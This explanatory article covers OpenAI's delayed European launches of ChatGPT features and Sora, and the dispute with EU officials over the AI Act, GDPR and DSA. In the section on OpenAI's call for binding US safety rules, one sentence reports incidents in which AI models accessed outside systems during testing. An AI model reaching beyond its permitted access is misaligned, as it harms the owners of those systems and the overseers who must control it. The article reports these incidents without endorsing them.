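# OpenAI's late product launches in Europe and the dispute over EU regulation

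## What OpenAI launched late in Europe

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has several times released a product in the United States weeks or months before releasing it in Europe. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has attributed such delays to European rules. EU officials deny that their laws hold products back.

Most of OpenAI's recorded late launches in Europe involve three products. Advanced Voice Mode is a ChatGPT feature for spoken, real-time conversation. Sora generated short videos from written descriptions. ChatGPT memory lets the chatbot use facts from a person's earlier conversations, and OpenAI has launched three main versions of it since 2024.

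### The places and the laws

When OpenAI holds a product back from "Europe", it usually means three places at once: the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The European Economic Area (EEA) consists of the EU states plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which take on much of the EU's single-market law without being members. The UK and Switzerland are outside it. (OpenAI is not always careful about this. One entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company's running log of changes, counts the UK as part of the EEA.)

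Four EU laws come up in the dispute:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs the use of personal data. The UK kept a near-identical version when it left the EU, and Switzerland has a data protection act of its own.
- The AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates artificial intelligence directly. Its duties apply in stages. It does not apply in the UK or Switzerland.
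- The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties on online services for illegal content and systemic risk. It does not apply in the UK or Switzerland either.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition duties on the largest platforms, such as Apple's. The UK and Switzerland are outside its reach too.

All four apply based on the user's location rather than the company's, so an American firm with customers in France has to obey them there. A ChatGPT subscriber in London is protected by a law very similar to the GDPR, but not by any of the other three.

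### The dates

The table gives dates for individuals who pay for ChatGPT. Companies and universities sometimes got a product earlier, and people on the free plan sometimes later.

| Product | First release | Who had to wait | Arrival in Europe | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 2024 version | 29 April 2024 | Europe, South Korea | No date in OpenAI's log | Unknown |
| Advanced Voice Mode | 24 September 2024 | EEA, UK, Switzerland | UK: 28 September 2024. EEA and Switzerland: 22 October 2024 | 4 days; 28 days |
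| Sora | 9 December 2024 | EEA, UK, Switzerland | 28 February 2025 | 81 days |
| Memory, 2025 version | 10 April 2025 | EEA, UK, Switzerland | 8 to 9 May 2025 | 28 to 29 days |
| Memory, 2026 version | 4 June 2026 | Every country except the US | No date in OpenAI's log | Unknown |

### Advanced Voice Mode

OpenAI demonstrated the new voice feature in May 2024, together with GPT-4o, the model behind it. Its selling point was speed, and according to Neowin's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode now available for Plus subscribers in the UK* (2024), it could answer in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person does in conversation. Limited testing began at the end of July.

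OpenAI released Advanced Voice widely on 24 September 2024 to subscribers of Plus, its $20-a-month plan for individuals, and Team, its plan for small organisations. In a separate post that day, OpenAI said the feature was not yet available in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*.

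Four days later, on 28 September, OpenAI posted that Plus users in the UK now had the feature. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) puts the British launch in early October, but the date on OpenAI's post is better evidence.

In the rest of Europe, organisations got Advanced Voice Mode before individual users. OpenAI announced on 1 October that everyone on its Team, Enterprise (for large companies) and Edu (for universities) plans would get the feature that week, wherever they were. The same post, reproduced in LatestLY's *OpenAI Rolling Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode for Enterprise, Edu and Teams* (2024), promised Plus and free users in the EU only that they would be kept updated. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Advanced Voice mode is unavailable in the EU* also reports that European organisations were starting to get the feature while Plus subscribers were still waiting. For about three weeks, a German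 office worker might therefore have been able to talk to ChatGPT through an employer's account but not through a personal Plus subscription.

Plus subscribers in the EU, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein got access to Advanced Voice Mode on 22 October, 28 days after its first release. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024), they could previously reach it only through a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Most American subscribers had waited more than four months between the May demonstration and the September release.

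A second European delay followed within two months. On 12 December 2024 OpenAI began letting people share live video and their screens with ChatGPT in Advanced Voice Mode. It left out individual subscribers on the Plus plan and the more expensive Pro plan in the EU, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. This time it did not exclude the UK. The log has no entry for the feature's arrival in the excluded countries.

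OpenAI plans to retire Advanced Voice Mode on 11 December 2026, except for live video and screen sharing, which still depend on it. Its successor, GPT-Live, came out in July 2026 for free and paying users in what OpenAI called "supported regions". The announcement included no exception for Europe.

### Sora

Sora had the longest delay of the three products for which both dates are known. OpenAI released it on 9 December 2024 as a separate website for Plus and Pro subscribers. It could make clips of up to 20 seconds, and a Plus subscription covered up to 50 low-resolution videos a month. OpenAI stated in a footnote to *Sora is here* (2024) that people could use Sora everywhere ChatGPT was available except in the UK, Switzerland and the EEA. It wrote that it hoped to expand access "in the coming months".

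OpenAI opened Sora to paying subscribers in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Liechtenstein and Iceland on 28 February 2025, 81 days after Sora's initial launch. *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP in The Peninsula, covers the release and includes Altman's explanation that the delay was to "comply with regulation". Britain waited as long as the EU for Sora, although it had waited only four days for Advanced Voice Mode. There is no sign that European companies and universities got Sora early, since OpenAI did not include it in the Team, Enterprise or Edu plans at launch.

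OpenAI withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026, about 503 days after its launch. Europeans had no access for the first 81 days, or roughly a sixth of the product's life, so the delay mattered more than it would have for a longer-lived product.

In between, on 30 September 2025, OpenAI released a second generation of the model, Sora 2, with an invitation-only iPhone app. It launched first in the United States and Canada, so most of the world had to wait that time.

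### ChatGPT memory

The three versions of memory work differently, and OpenAI restricted each of them in a different way.

The 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory was a list of notes. A user could tell ChatGPT to remember something, such as a trip to Singapore in July, and ChatGPT would save it for later chats. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2026 version, says that ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation, usually needed a strong cue to do so, and kept them after they had gone out of date. OpenAI tested the feature on a small group from February 2024 and opened it to Plus subscribers on 29 April, except in Europe and South Korea, where it promised to launch the feature "soon". BGR's *ChatGPT’s memory feature is rolling out widely* (2024), by a Plus subscriber based in Europe, notes that OpenAI did not explain the exception. The log does not record when the feature reached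 either place. It was presumably available in Europe by May 2025, when OpenAI launched the next version there as an addition to it.

That next version could draw on past chats as well as saved notes. ChatGPT used a background process to go through a person's chat history and work out what was worth keeping. Plus and Pro subscribers began to get it on 10 April 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) lists the EEA, the UK and Switzerland as exceptions. OpenAI's log lists the European rollout under 8 May. In a post on 9 May, reproduced by LatestLY (2025), the company announced that the rollout was complete. Users there therefore waited 28 days for it to start and 29 for it to finish, almost exactly as long as the EU waited for Advanced Voice Mode.

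When the memory upgrade reached the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, it was off until users turned it on in settings. Elsewhere, anyone who already had memory switched on received the upgrade automatically. On 3 June 2025, OpenAI extended a lighter version, limited to recent chats, to free users. Europe was included from the first day, but free users there had to agree to the feature at a prompt. The length of the delay does not reflect these opt-in requirements, which may well have had more effect than the four-week wait on how many Europeans ended up using memory.

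OpenAI released some smaller upgrades in Europe at the same time as elsewhere. In October 2025 it let ChatGPT start managing its saved memories automatically, and in January 2026 it improved ChatGPT's search for details in old chats. It described both as global releases for Plus and Pro users.

OpenAI began rolling out the third version on 4 June 2026. The background process is now the core of the system, and ChatGPT revises what it has stored as time passes. For example, "is going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". Plus and Pro users in the United States got it first, and OpenAI wrote that other countries would follow "over the coming weeks". The rollout across plans and countries was still under way on 12 June.

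Its present status in Europe is unclear. OpenAI's log has no later entry on the rollout up to 30 October 2026. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies the log's newer entries, has none up to 2 December. This is weak evidence of a long delay, because OpenAI had told users to expect a notice inside ChatGPT when the feature reached them, and it could have switched the feature on country by country without another public announcement. The June launch also treated Europe no differently from Canada or Japan, so it is a better example of OpenAI launching first in the United States than of it singling out Europe.

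### Smaller features, and what arrived on time

OpenAI's log contains many smaller cases, and they have become more frequent as ChatGPT has moved from answering questions to acting on people's files and computers. The waits vary widely in length.

Some delays were short. In May 2025 OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers connect ChatGPT's research tool to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, but subscribers in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland had to wait a week. Pro users in the same countries also waited a week, from 13 to 20 August 2026, for Computer History, which lets ChatGPT refer to a record of what someone has been doing on a Mac.

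Other features took longer to reach Europe. OpenAI launched a library for uploaded files in March 2026, and users in the EEA had access by 14 May, 52 days after the launch. In August 2025, individual European subscribers still could not use connections to services such as Dropbox and SharePoint, three months after OpenAI began introducing them elsewhere, although Team customers worldwide had them from the start.

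The most recent case is the "dot", an agent that has its own cloud computer and keeps working on a person's tasks between conversations. OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026 for Pro and Business Premium users, but excluded Pro users in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. According to Releasebot's copy of the log, those users got access on 2 December, 64 days later. OpenAI announced no such exclusion for Business Premium. As with Advanced Voice Mode, the restriction applied to individuals but not to organisations.

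OpenAI has narrowed the availability of a few features to the United States over time. In January 2026, it began offering Health, a part of ChatGPT that connects to medical records, to a small group of users outside the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. It launched Health more widely in July, but only in the United States, and in November it still described Health as available only there.

The European delays concern particular features built around OpenAI's models, especially those that handle voice, video, personal history or the contents of someone's computer. OpenAI released GPT-5 worldwide in August 2025, and on 7 October 2026 it began rolling out GPT-6 globally in ChatGPT's ordinary chat, the product most people use. ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, opened in July 2026 in every region where OpenAI offers ChatGPT, though paying customers got it in stages. OpenAI also introduces some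 products outside the United States first. It launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India and piloted group chats in New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

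## OpenAI's case that European rules slow its launches

Altman has publicly complained that European rules delay particular products. In its policy papers for Brussels, OpenAI argues more broadly that the EU has too many overlapping rules and that they hold back its economy. OpenAI has published far more in support of this broader argument than on the delays.

### What Altman said

Altman complained most directly on 9 December 2024, the day OpenAI released Sora but left out Europe. He said on the launch livestream, "We're going to try our hardest to be able to launch there." He gave no timeline and, according to Futurism, expected a European launch to take a while. Futurism and Euronews (2024) guessed that regulation was the obstacle.

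Altman confirmed the guess in a post the same day. In passages quoted by AFP in The Peninsula, he mentioned needing to "comply with regulation" and warned that OpenAI's later products might have "delayed launches" in Europe and that "there may be some we just can't offer". He named no law in those passages. Hersey (2024) reported in *OpenAI video generator Sora not rolling out in UK, EU* that OpenAI was slightly more specific with the news service MLex, citing rules on online safety and content moderation.

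The post makes a mild claim about late launches and a stronger one about products that OpenAI "just can't offer." A launch can be late simply because compliance takes time. For OpenAI to be unable to offer a product, the product would have to conflict outright with a law, or cost more to adapt than the European market is worth. Sora did launch in Europe, though late, and AFP quotes no example of a product that could never launch there.

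Altman was more conciliatory two months later, at a panel discussion at Berlin's Technical University on 7 February 2025. Asked about the AI Act, he replied, "We will comply with the law and respect the wishes of the European people," according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman warns EU regulation may hold Europe back* (2025). He acknowledged that different regulatory regimes have benefits, but warned that Europe's rules would have economic effects, which would eventually become "societal impacts". He wanted OpenAI to be able to launch in Europe as quickly as elsewhere, and thought it was in Europe's interest not to fall behind in adopting AI.

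He also told the students that Europeans would have to decide how to set their own rules. "We'll obviously comply with whatever they are," he said (Kuegeler, 2025, *OpenAI's Altman envisions Stargate-like programme for Europe*). Altman had taken a harder line in May 2023, when he said that OpenAI would pull out of Europe if it could not comply, according to The Decoder's *AI overregulation* (2023).

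In Berlin, Altman also said he would love to build a European version of Stargate, the American programme to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, which cites a Bloomberg report, he said such projects would depend on the EU's rules.

An op-ed by Altman followed in the French newspaper Le Monde on 8 February, just before an international AI summit in Paris. According to The Asia Business Daily, he urged European regulators to consider how their decisions would affect future opportunities while others moved ahead. For growth and jobs, he wrote, "we must allow innovators to innovate, builders to build and developers to develop". Cyprus Mail's *Paris AI summit draws world leaders and CEOs eager for lighter regulation* (2025) quotes that line and reports a similar worry from the summit's host, the French president Emmanuel Macron, who thought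 it dangerous to have no rules but also saw a risk in Europe giving itself too many.

### The argument and its evidence

Put together, these statements make an argument in four steps:

1. European law places duties on AI products that other markets do not.
2. OpenAI needs time to meet those duties, so its products arrive later in Europe, or never.
3. Europeans therefore adopt AI more slowly.
4. Slower adoption means weaker growth, and in time the economic damage becomes social damage.

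OpenAI has evidence that Europe imposes extra duties and that AI raises productivity. It offers little evidence that those duties delay launches or that late launches slow adoption, the claims that matter most in this dispute.

OpenAI's best-known figures on the extra duties come from its first EU Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals published in April 2025. The company counted about 100 laws and 270 regulators across the 27 member states, according to heise online's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU*. OpenAI's own experience is better evidence, because these totals cover technology in general and do not show how many of the laws apply to a chatbot's voice or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants Europe to build the infrastructure it needs* notes that the company has faced data protection authorities in several member states, and that Italy's authority fined it millions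 of euros in 2024. That history gives OpenAI a reason to be careful with features that handle personal data.

Legal duties can delay a launch even if no regulator forbids it. If OpenAI has to document how a new feature uses personal data and perhaps change some settings, and could be fined for a mistake, it would be sensible to finish that work before launching in Europe. It would have no reason to make Americans wait. Europeans would then get the feature a few weeks later, even if every official behaved reasonably. This is the strongest version of OpenAI's case, and it is plausible. But Altman's statements do not describe the legal work done during the 28-day wait for Advanced Voice Mode or the 81-day wait for Sora, so outsiders cannot use them to check how much of either wait was due to that work.

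OpenAI's own adoption figures fit the argument badly. Its *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), the successor to the 2025 paper, measures use of ChatGPT's "thinking capabilities" by the number of reasoning tokens (units of text that a model produces while working through a problem) the median Plus subscriber uses each month. EU countries are on average 17% above the global figure. OpenAI also reports that Germany and the UK are among its largest markets for business customers outside the United States, and that France and the Netherlands are among the fastest-growing.

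Altman could still be right, because the 17% figure measures only how intensively paying subscribers use the product. It leaves out people who would have subscribed for Sora or a better memory, and Europe might have been further ahead without the delays. Still, the figure shows no sign that late launches reduced European use. Use varies more within the EU, where the heaviest-using member state is about 40% above the lightest and nine member states fall below the global average. EU law is broadly the same in all of them, and OpenAI's launch dates usually are too, so something else must explain most of that gap.

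OpenAI's claim that adopting AI leads to growth has the best independent support of any part of its case. The company cites a study from the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, which estimates that AI raises European labour productivity by around 4%. OpenAI also found that workers at companies using its tools report saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. Both figures concern the use of AI at work in general, so they are weak evidence of the harm from getting one feature a month late, particularly since European employers got Advanced Voice Mode before individual subscribers did.

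### What OpenAI asks Brussels to change

The 2025 Blueprint was blunter than Altman had been in Berlin. In it, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on EU policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI", according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*. Lehane cited Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who had said the EU's accumulated rules held back competitiveness. The Blueprint also warned that if Europe did not attract AI investment, the money would go elsewhere, possibly to projects backed by undemocratic governments.

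OpenAI's actual requests were milder. In its summary, the company asked for "simplifying the digital rulebook, eliminating redundant or obsolete proposals and harmonizing rules". It also wanted a single legal structure for start-ups across the EU by 2026. It supported the AI Act's central aim of making AI systems safe and did not ask for the law's repeal, but it objected to having many authorities apply many laws. Much of the Blueprint concerned public spending rather than regulation. OpenAI proposed raising the EU's computing capacity by at least 300% by 2030, creating a €1 billion fund for pilot projects and training 100 million Europeans in basic AI skills.

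OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in most of the changes it wants in Europe. The Decoder pointed out that the company favoured protectionist measures at home, such as strict export controls on advanced models, while urging Europe to open up and deregulate. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, argued in an op-ed quoted by PYMNTS that weaker AI rules would help large American companies more than European start-ups.

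In July 2025 OpenAI announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers of models such as GPT-5 comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* supports the Code but criticizes Europe's wider focus on regulation: "Too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation." The company also asked the EU to make compliance "as simple and streamlined as possible" for European start-ups and smaller businesses.

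In that statement, OpenAI described the Code as reinforcing things it already did, such as publishing safety reports with its major models and bringing in outside testers. If so, this part of the AI Act should have added little work and is unlikely to have caused any delay. OpenAI also asked the EU to assess how its "regulatory settings might affect the pace of AI adoption". That is a reasonable request, but Altman had been treating the connection as already known.

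OpenAI raised harmonisation again in October 2025, when it and Allied for Startups, a lobby group, published 20 proposals from a workshop in Brussels with 63 participants. One proposal, called "Relentless Harmonisation", was to reduce national differences in digital law, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Hacktivate AI report urges Europe to cut red tape* (2025).

By January 2026 OpenAI had softened its tone and was describing a different problem. Blueprint 2.0 calls the "capability overhang", the gap between what AI systems can already do and how people and businesses use them, Europe's primary challenge. As an example, it reports that 55% of large EU firms used AI in 2025, compared with just over 17% of small ones. The problem it describes is that people aren't using products they already have, and it does not mention delayed launches.

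OpenAI's paper praises the Commission for "welcome steps to ease compliance timelines" for local companies. It also supports the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's 2025 package to simplify EU digital law. "Europe must not stand in its own way," Lehane wrote in the foreword. The paper's main legal request is a one-year effort to align the definitions and thresholds in the EU's digital laws, because it says "overlapping requirements and legal uncertainty" could draw resources away from safety. OpenAI also wants the EU and other countries to recognise each other's safety tests. Both changes would presumably help a company trying to launch everywhere on the same day, though OpenAI does not make that argument.

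OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July as the AI Act entered its next phase, is even milder in tone. By then the company had endorsed a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, and asked only that rules be "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". These 2026 statements appeared under Lehane's name or the company's, not Altman's.

### The call for binding rules in the United States

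On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked the US Congress to regulate it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", or rules that depend on what a model can do. The proposed rules included common testing requirements, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. Developers would also have to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent, and notify any organisation whose systems a model had broken into. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that the request followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers had accessed outside systems during testing.

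Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) understandably describes OpenAI's call for such rules as a reversal. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman and three other technology executives had urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, said afterwards that all four had agreed that heavy-handed, EU-style regulation would be disastrous. That is Cruz's summary, but Altman also used the word "disastrous" about requiring government approval before a model's release, according to *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*.

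OpenAI has not changed its position on approval. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory evaluation before deployment among the requests, but Lehane's post mentions such a check only as OpenAI's own practice before wider use of a model inside the company. OpenAI did acknowledge changing its mind on some of the four California bills it endorsed that day, citing the recent jump in AI capabilities.

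The call may conflict with the complaint about Europe, depending on which European law is at issue. The American proposals resemble the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and Stanciuc describes them as close to what Brussels had just agreed to cut back. OpenAI has signed the Code that puts those rules into practice, so there is little conflict over them. The products that reached Europe late raise different questions, such as what ChatGPT may remember about a person or what OpenAI must do about illegal videos. A company can consistently want both strict testing of dangerous models and lighter rules on personal data.

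OpenAI also wants similar kinds of rules in the United States and Europe. Lehane would limit the American safety requirements to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt start-ups. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks. It has likewise asked in Europe for harmonised rules and easier compliance for small companies.

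Lehane's argument conflicts with Altman's general argument from early 2025 that regulation slows adoption and hurts growth. Lehane now writes, "Strong safeguards are not a concession against innovation," because people will not adopt a technology they do not trust. OpenAI had already applied this reasoning to Europe in January, when its *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026) called trust "a precondition for AI's success" there. If rules can speed up adoption by building trust as well as slow it by delaying products, OpenAI cannot make its case by pointing to a delay alone. It would need to show that a particular European rule prevents more adoption than it encourages, and it has not tried to.

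## How Brussels answered

EU officials have mostly answered the complaint about their rules in general terms. Their most direct exchange with Altman was in May 2023, more than a year before Europe had to wait for Advanced Voice Mode or Sora. The European Commission, the EU's executive, does not appear to have replied publicly to Altman's complaint about Sora or to the delay of Advanced Voice Mode, and it is unclear whether it ever commented on ChatGPT memory. The EU's position therefore has to be inferred from officials' remarks about a draft law, Apple and American companies in general.

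### The exchange of May 2023

Altman was touring Europe in May 2023 while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. On 24 May, on the sidelines of a panel discussion at University College London, he said OpenAI would try to comply with the law but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He warned that there were technical limits to what the company could do.

Altman objected to how the draft law might classify OpenAI's systems, according to Perrigo (2023) in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*. The draft sorted AI systems by risk, and its wording might have put ChatGPT and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in the "high risk" category, which carried extra safety requirements. OpenAI thought that general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. Altman called the law "not inherently flawed" but said that the details mattered. DW's *OpenAI CEO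 rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that he also told Reuters the draft "would be overregulating", though he had heard that the EU would pull it back.

Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, replied on Twitter the next day. "There is no point in attempting blackmail," he wrote, and denied that Europe was "holding up the rollout of generative AI" by "crafting a clear framework", according to AFP. He also said the rules were for citizens' security and well-being and that "this cannot be bargained", according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler. He thought they would also help innovation by making Europe "a frontrunner in trustworthy AI".

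Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said lawmakers would not let American companies blackmail them. If OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data governance, transparency, safety and security, she said, "their systems aren't fit for the European market". The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) also quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, who expected individual changes to the draft but no change of direction. Altman reportedly cancelled a planned visit to Brussels.

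On 26 May, two days after his original remark, Altman tweeted that OpenAI "of course" had "no plans to leave". According to Reuters' *EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June* (2023), Breton arranged to meet him in San Francisco in June and hoped to recruit OpenAI to a voluntary pact, whose members would apply the AI Act's rules before they became binding. By Breton's account, Altman said at the meeting that people had misinterpreted him and that OpenAI would follow the regulation, including on watermarking AI-generated content. In *'No one will leave' the EU market because of new AI rules*, Breton told Mc Mahon and Liboreiro (2023) that "no one will leave" because no company could afford to give up so large a market.

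Breton was right that OpenAI would stay. But while the size of the European market is a reason to launch there eventually, a company loses little by launching a month late. His claim that a clear framework does not delay AI could not be tested in 2023, because the AI Act was only a draft. Italy had already briefly blocked ChatGPT under older data protection law, and let it return after OpenAI made concessions.

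The rules also turned out to be more negotiable than Breton suggested, and Lagodinsky's prediction has held up best. According to the European Commission's Q&A on the AI Act, chatbots have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The high-risk category covers particular uses, such as policing and border control, and general-purpose models have separate duties. This largely removes the problem Altman raised in London, whether or not his remarks influenced the rules.

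### Equal rules, company choices and consumer safety

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, defended the bloc's rules to Politico in February 2025, calling them "very fair" and "the same rules for everybody", whether American, European or Chinese. She was responding to complaints from the United States, where Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had compared EU fines to a tariff. Her remarks, which Meyer (2025) reports in *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions*, concerned American companies in general, not OpenAI.

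Virkkunen argues that obeying local law is a normal condition of doing business abroad, and that the EU asks no more of American companies than of their competitors. The Commission's record partly supports her. It has opened DSA cases against the Chinese-owned services TikTok and AliExpress, and in July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*. Meyer acknowledges that enforcement falls mostly on American companies, but thinks this is probably because they dominate the European market.

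This answers Zuckerberg well but Altman less well, because Altman complained about delay, and a rule that applies to everyone can slow everyone down. Some European AI companies joined Google and Meta in criticising an early draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying it could hinder AI development on the continent.

In June 2026 Virkkunen spoke more directly about late launches, though about Apple rather than OpenAI. Apple had not switched on Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, in the EU. "It's their own decision that they didn't turn it on yet," she said in Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), adding that "nothing" in the DMA was blocking Apple from bringing new products to market.

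The same argument would apply to OpenAI if no EU law prohibited its products, and Sora fits it quite well. The AI Act's first prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, and OpenAI launched Sora in the EU 26 days later, so those prohibitions did not rule it out.

A launch date can be a company's own decision and still depend on the law. Virkkunen denied that the DMA blocked Apple, whereas Altman had said that OpenAI needed to comply with regulation before launching Sora, and both could be right. Companies may also have to decide before they know exactly what a law requires. Virkkunen told Axios that the AI Act already covers AI agents and needs no update for them, but in questions and answers written before the 2026 amendment, the Commission described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". A cautious company could reasonably take that as a reason to wait.

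BEUC, a European consumer organisation, accepts that the law may keep some products out and thinks it should. Its spokesman Sébastien Pant told Euronews in April 2025 that if a company cannot guarantee that its AI product respects the law, "consumers are not missing out", because the product is not safe to release. He said companies should make new features comply before they reach the EU, and that it was not for legislation "to bend to new features". *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025), which quotes him, is about Google, Meta and Apple, so he was not commenting on OpenAI either.

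BEUC's view is strongest where Europeans eventually get a more protective version of a product. The 2025 memory upgrade, which arrived in Europe switched off, is a possible example. But Pant's argument assumes that a product is unsafe if its maker cannot yet guarantee that it is legal. Some products may be lawful from the start, and their makers may just need a few weeks to check. In those cases, Europeans miss out and get no extra protection.

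### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025 the Commission was still refusing to delay the AI Act, despite pressure from companies and several member states. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying part of the law.

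The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus. Lawmakers split off the part on the AI Act from the part on data rules and passed it quickly, because the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

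| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as in employment, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
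| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The law firm White & Case describes the other changes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Medium-sized companies get some of the relief that small ones already had, such as simpler technical documentation. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original law required them to ensure it. The amendment also adds a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

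OpenAI's main duties under the AI Act, those for general-purpose models, stayed in place. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against seeing the amendment as a broad pause.

The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, now has sole responsibility under the AI Act for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. This change is less prominent than the new dates but may help OpenAI more. The company had complained about many authorities applying many laws, and it should now deal mainly with one authority under the AI Act.

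With these changes, the Commission concedes some of OpenAI's general point. It says that consultations in 2025 "revealed implementation challenges" and that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. It expects the changes to lower compliance costs, and it wanted to reduce "governance fragmentation", which is close to OpenAI's complaint. In early 2025, Virkkunen had presented such simplification as Europe's own wish to cut red tape and denied that it was a response to American pressure.

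The EU conceded very little about the late launches in the amendment. The high-risk rules it postponed had not yet taken effect. They mostly cover areas such as hiring and medical devices, and would not normally apply to a chatbot's voice or memory features.

### The data rules

The other half of the Digital Omnibus, which is more relevant to ChatGPT memory, would amend the GDPR but is not yet law. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Final talks can begin once Parliament has agreed its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. That may take some work, because *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments proposed by members of Parliament. A news item of 17 November listed under netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* still describes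 the GDPR changes as planned.

The Council rejected the Commission's most far-reaching proposal, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data so that information would not always count as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. The EU's data protection authorities had objected to the change. The Council supported clearer legal grounds for training AI on personal data, with safeguards, and new provisions for using sensitive data in training.

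Ireland, which led the negotiations, said the changes would reduce compliance costs while maintaining existing policy goals. Critics see a loss of privacy, as in the headline of Rudl (2026), *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). Some doubt that the plan would help companies. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, argued that the Commission's original proposals on AI training would create more problems than they solved.

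Even if the Council's text became law, it might not bring new versions of memory to Europe any sooner. Its provisions on AI concern the data that developers use to train models, while the question with memory is what ChatGPT may store about a person and use in later conversations.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, five weeks after the EU eased the AI Act, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which gave OpenAI additional obligations under that law's strictest tier. Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

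OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. It must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses in areas such as illegal content, elections, public security, and the well-being of users and children. It must also undergo independent audits and give regulators and approved researchers access to data. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 6% of global revenue. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was preparing to meet the requirements.

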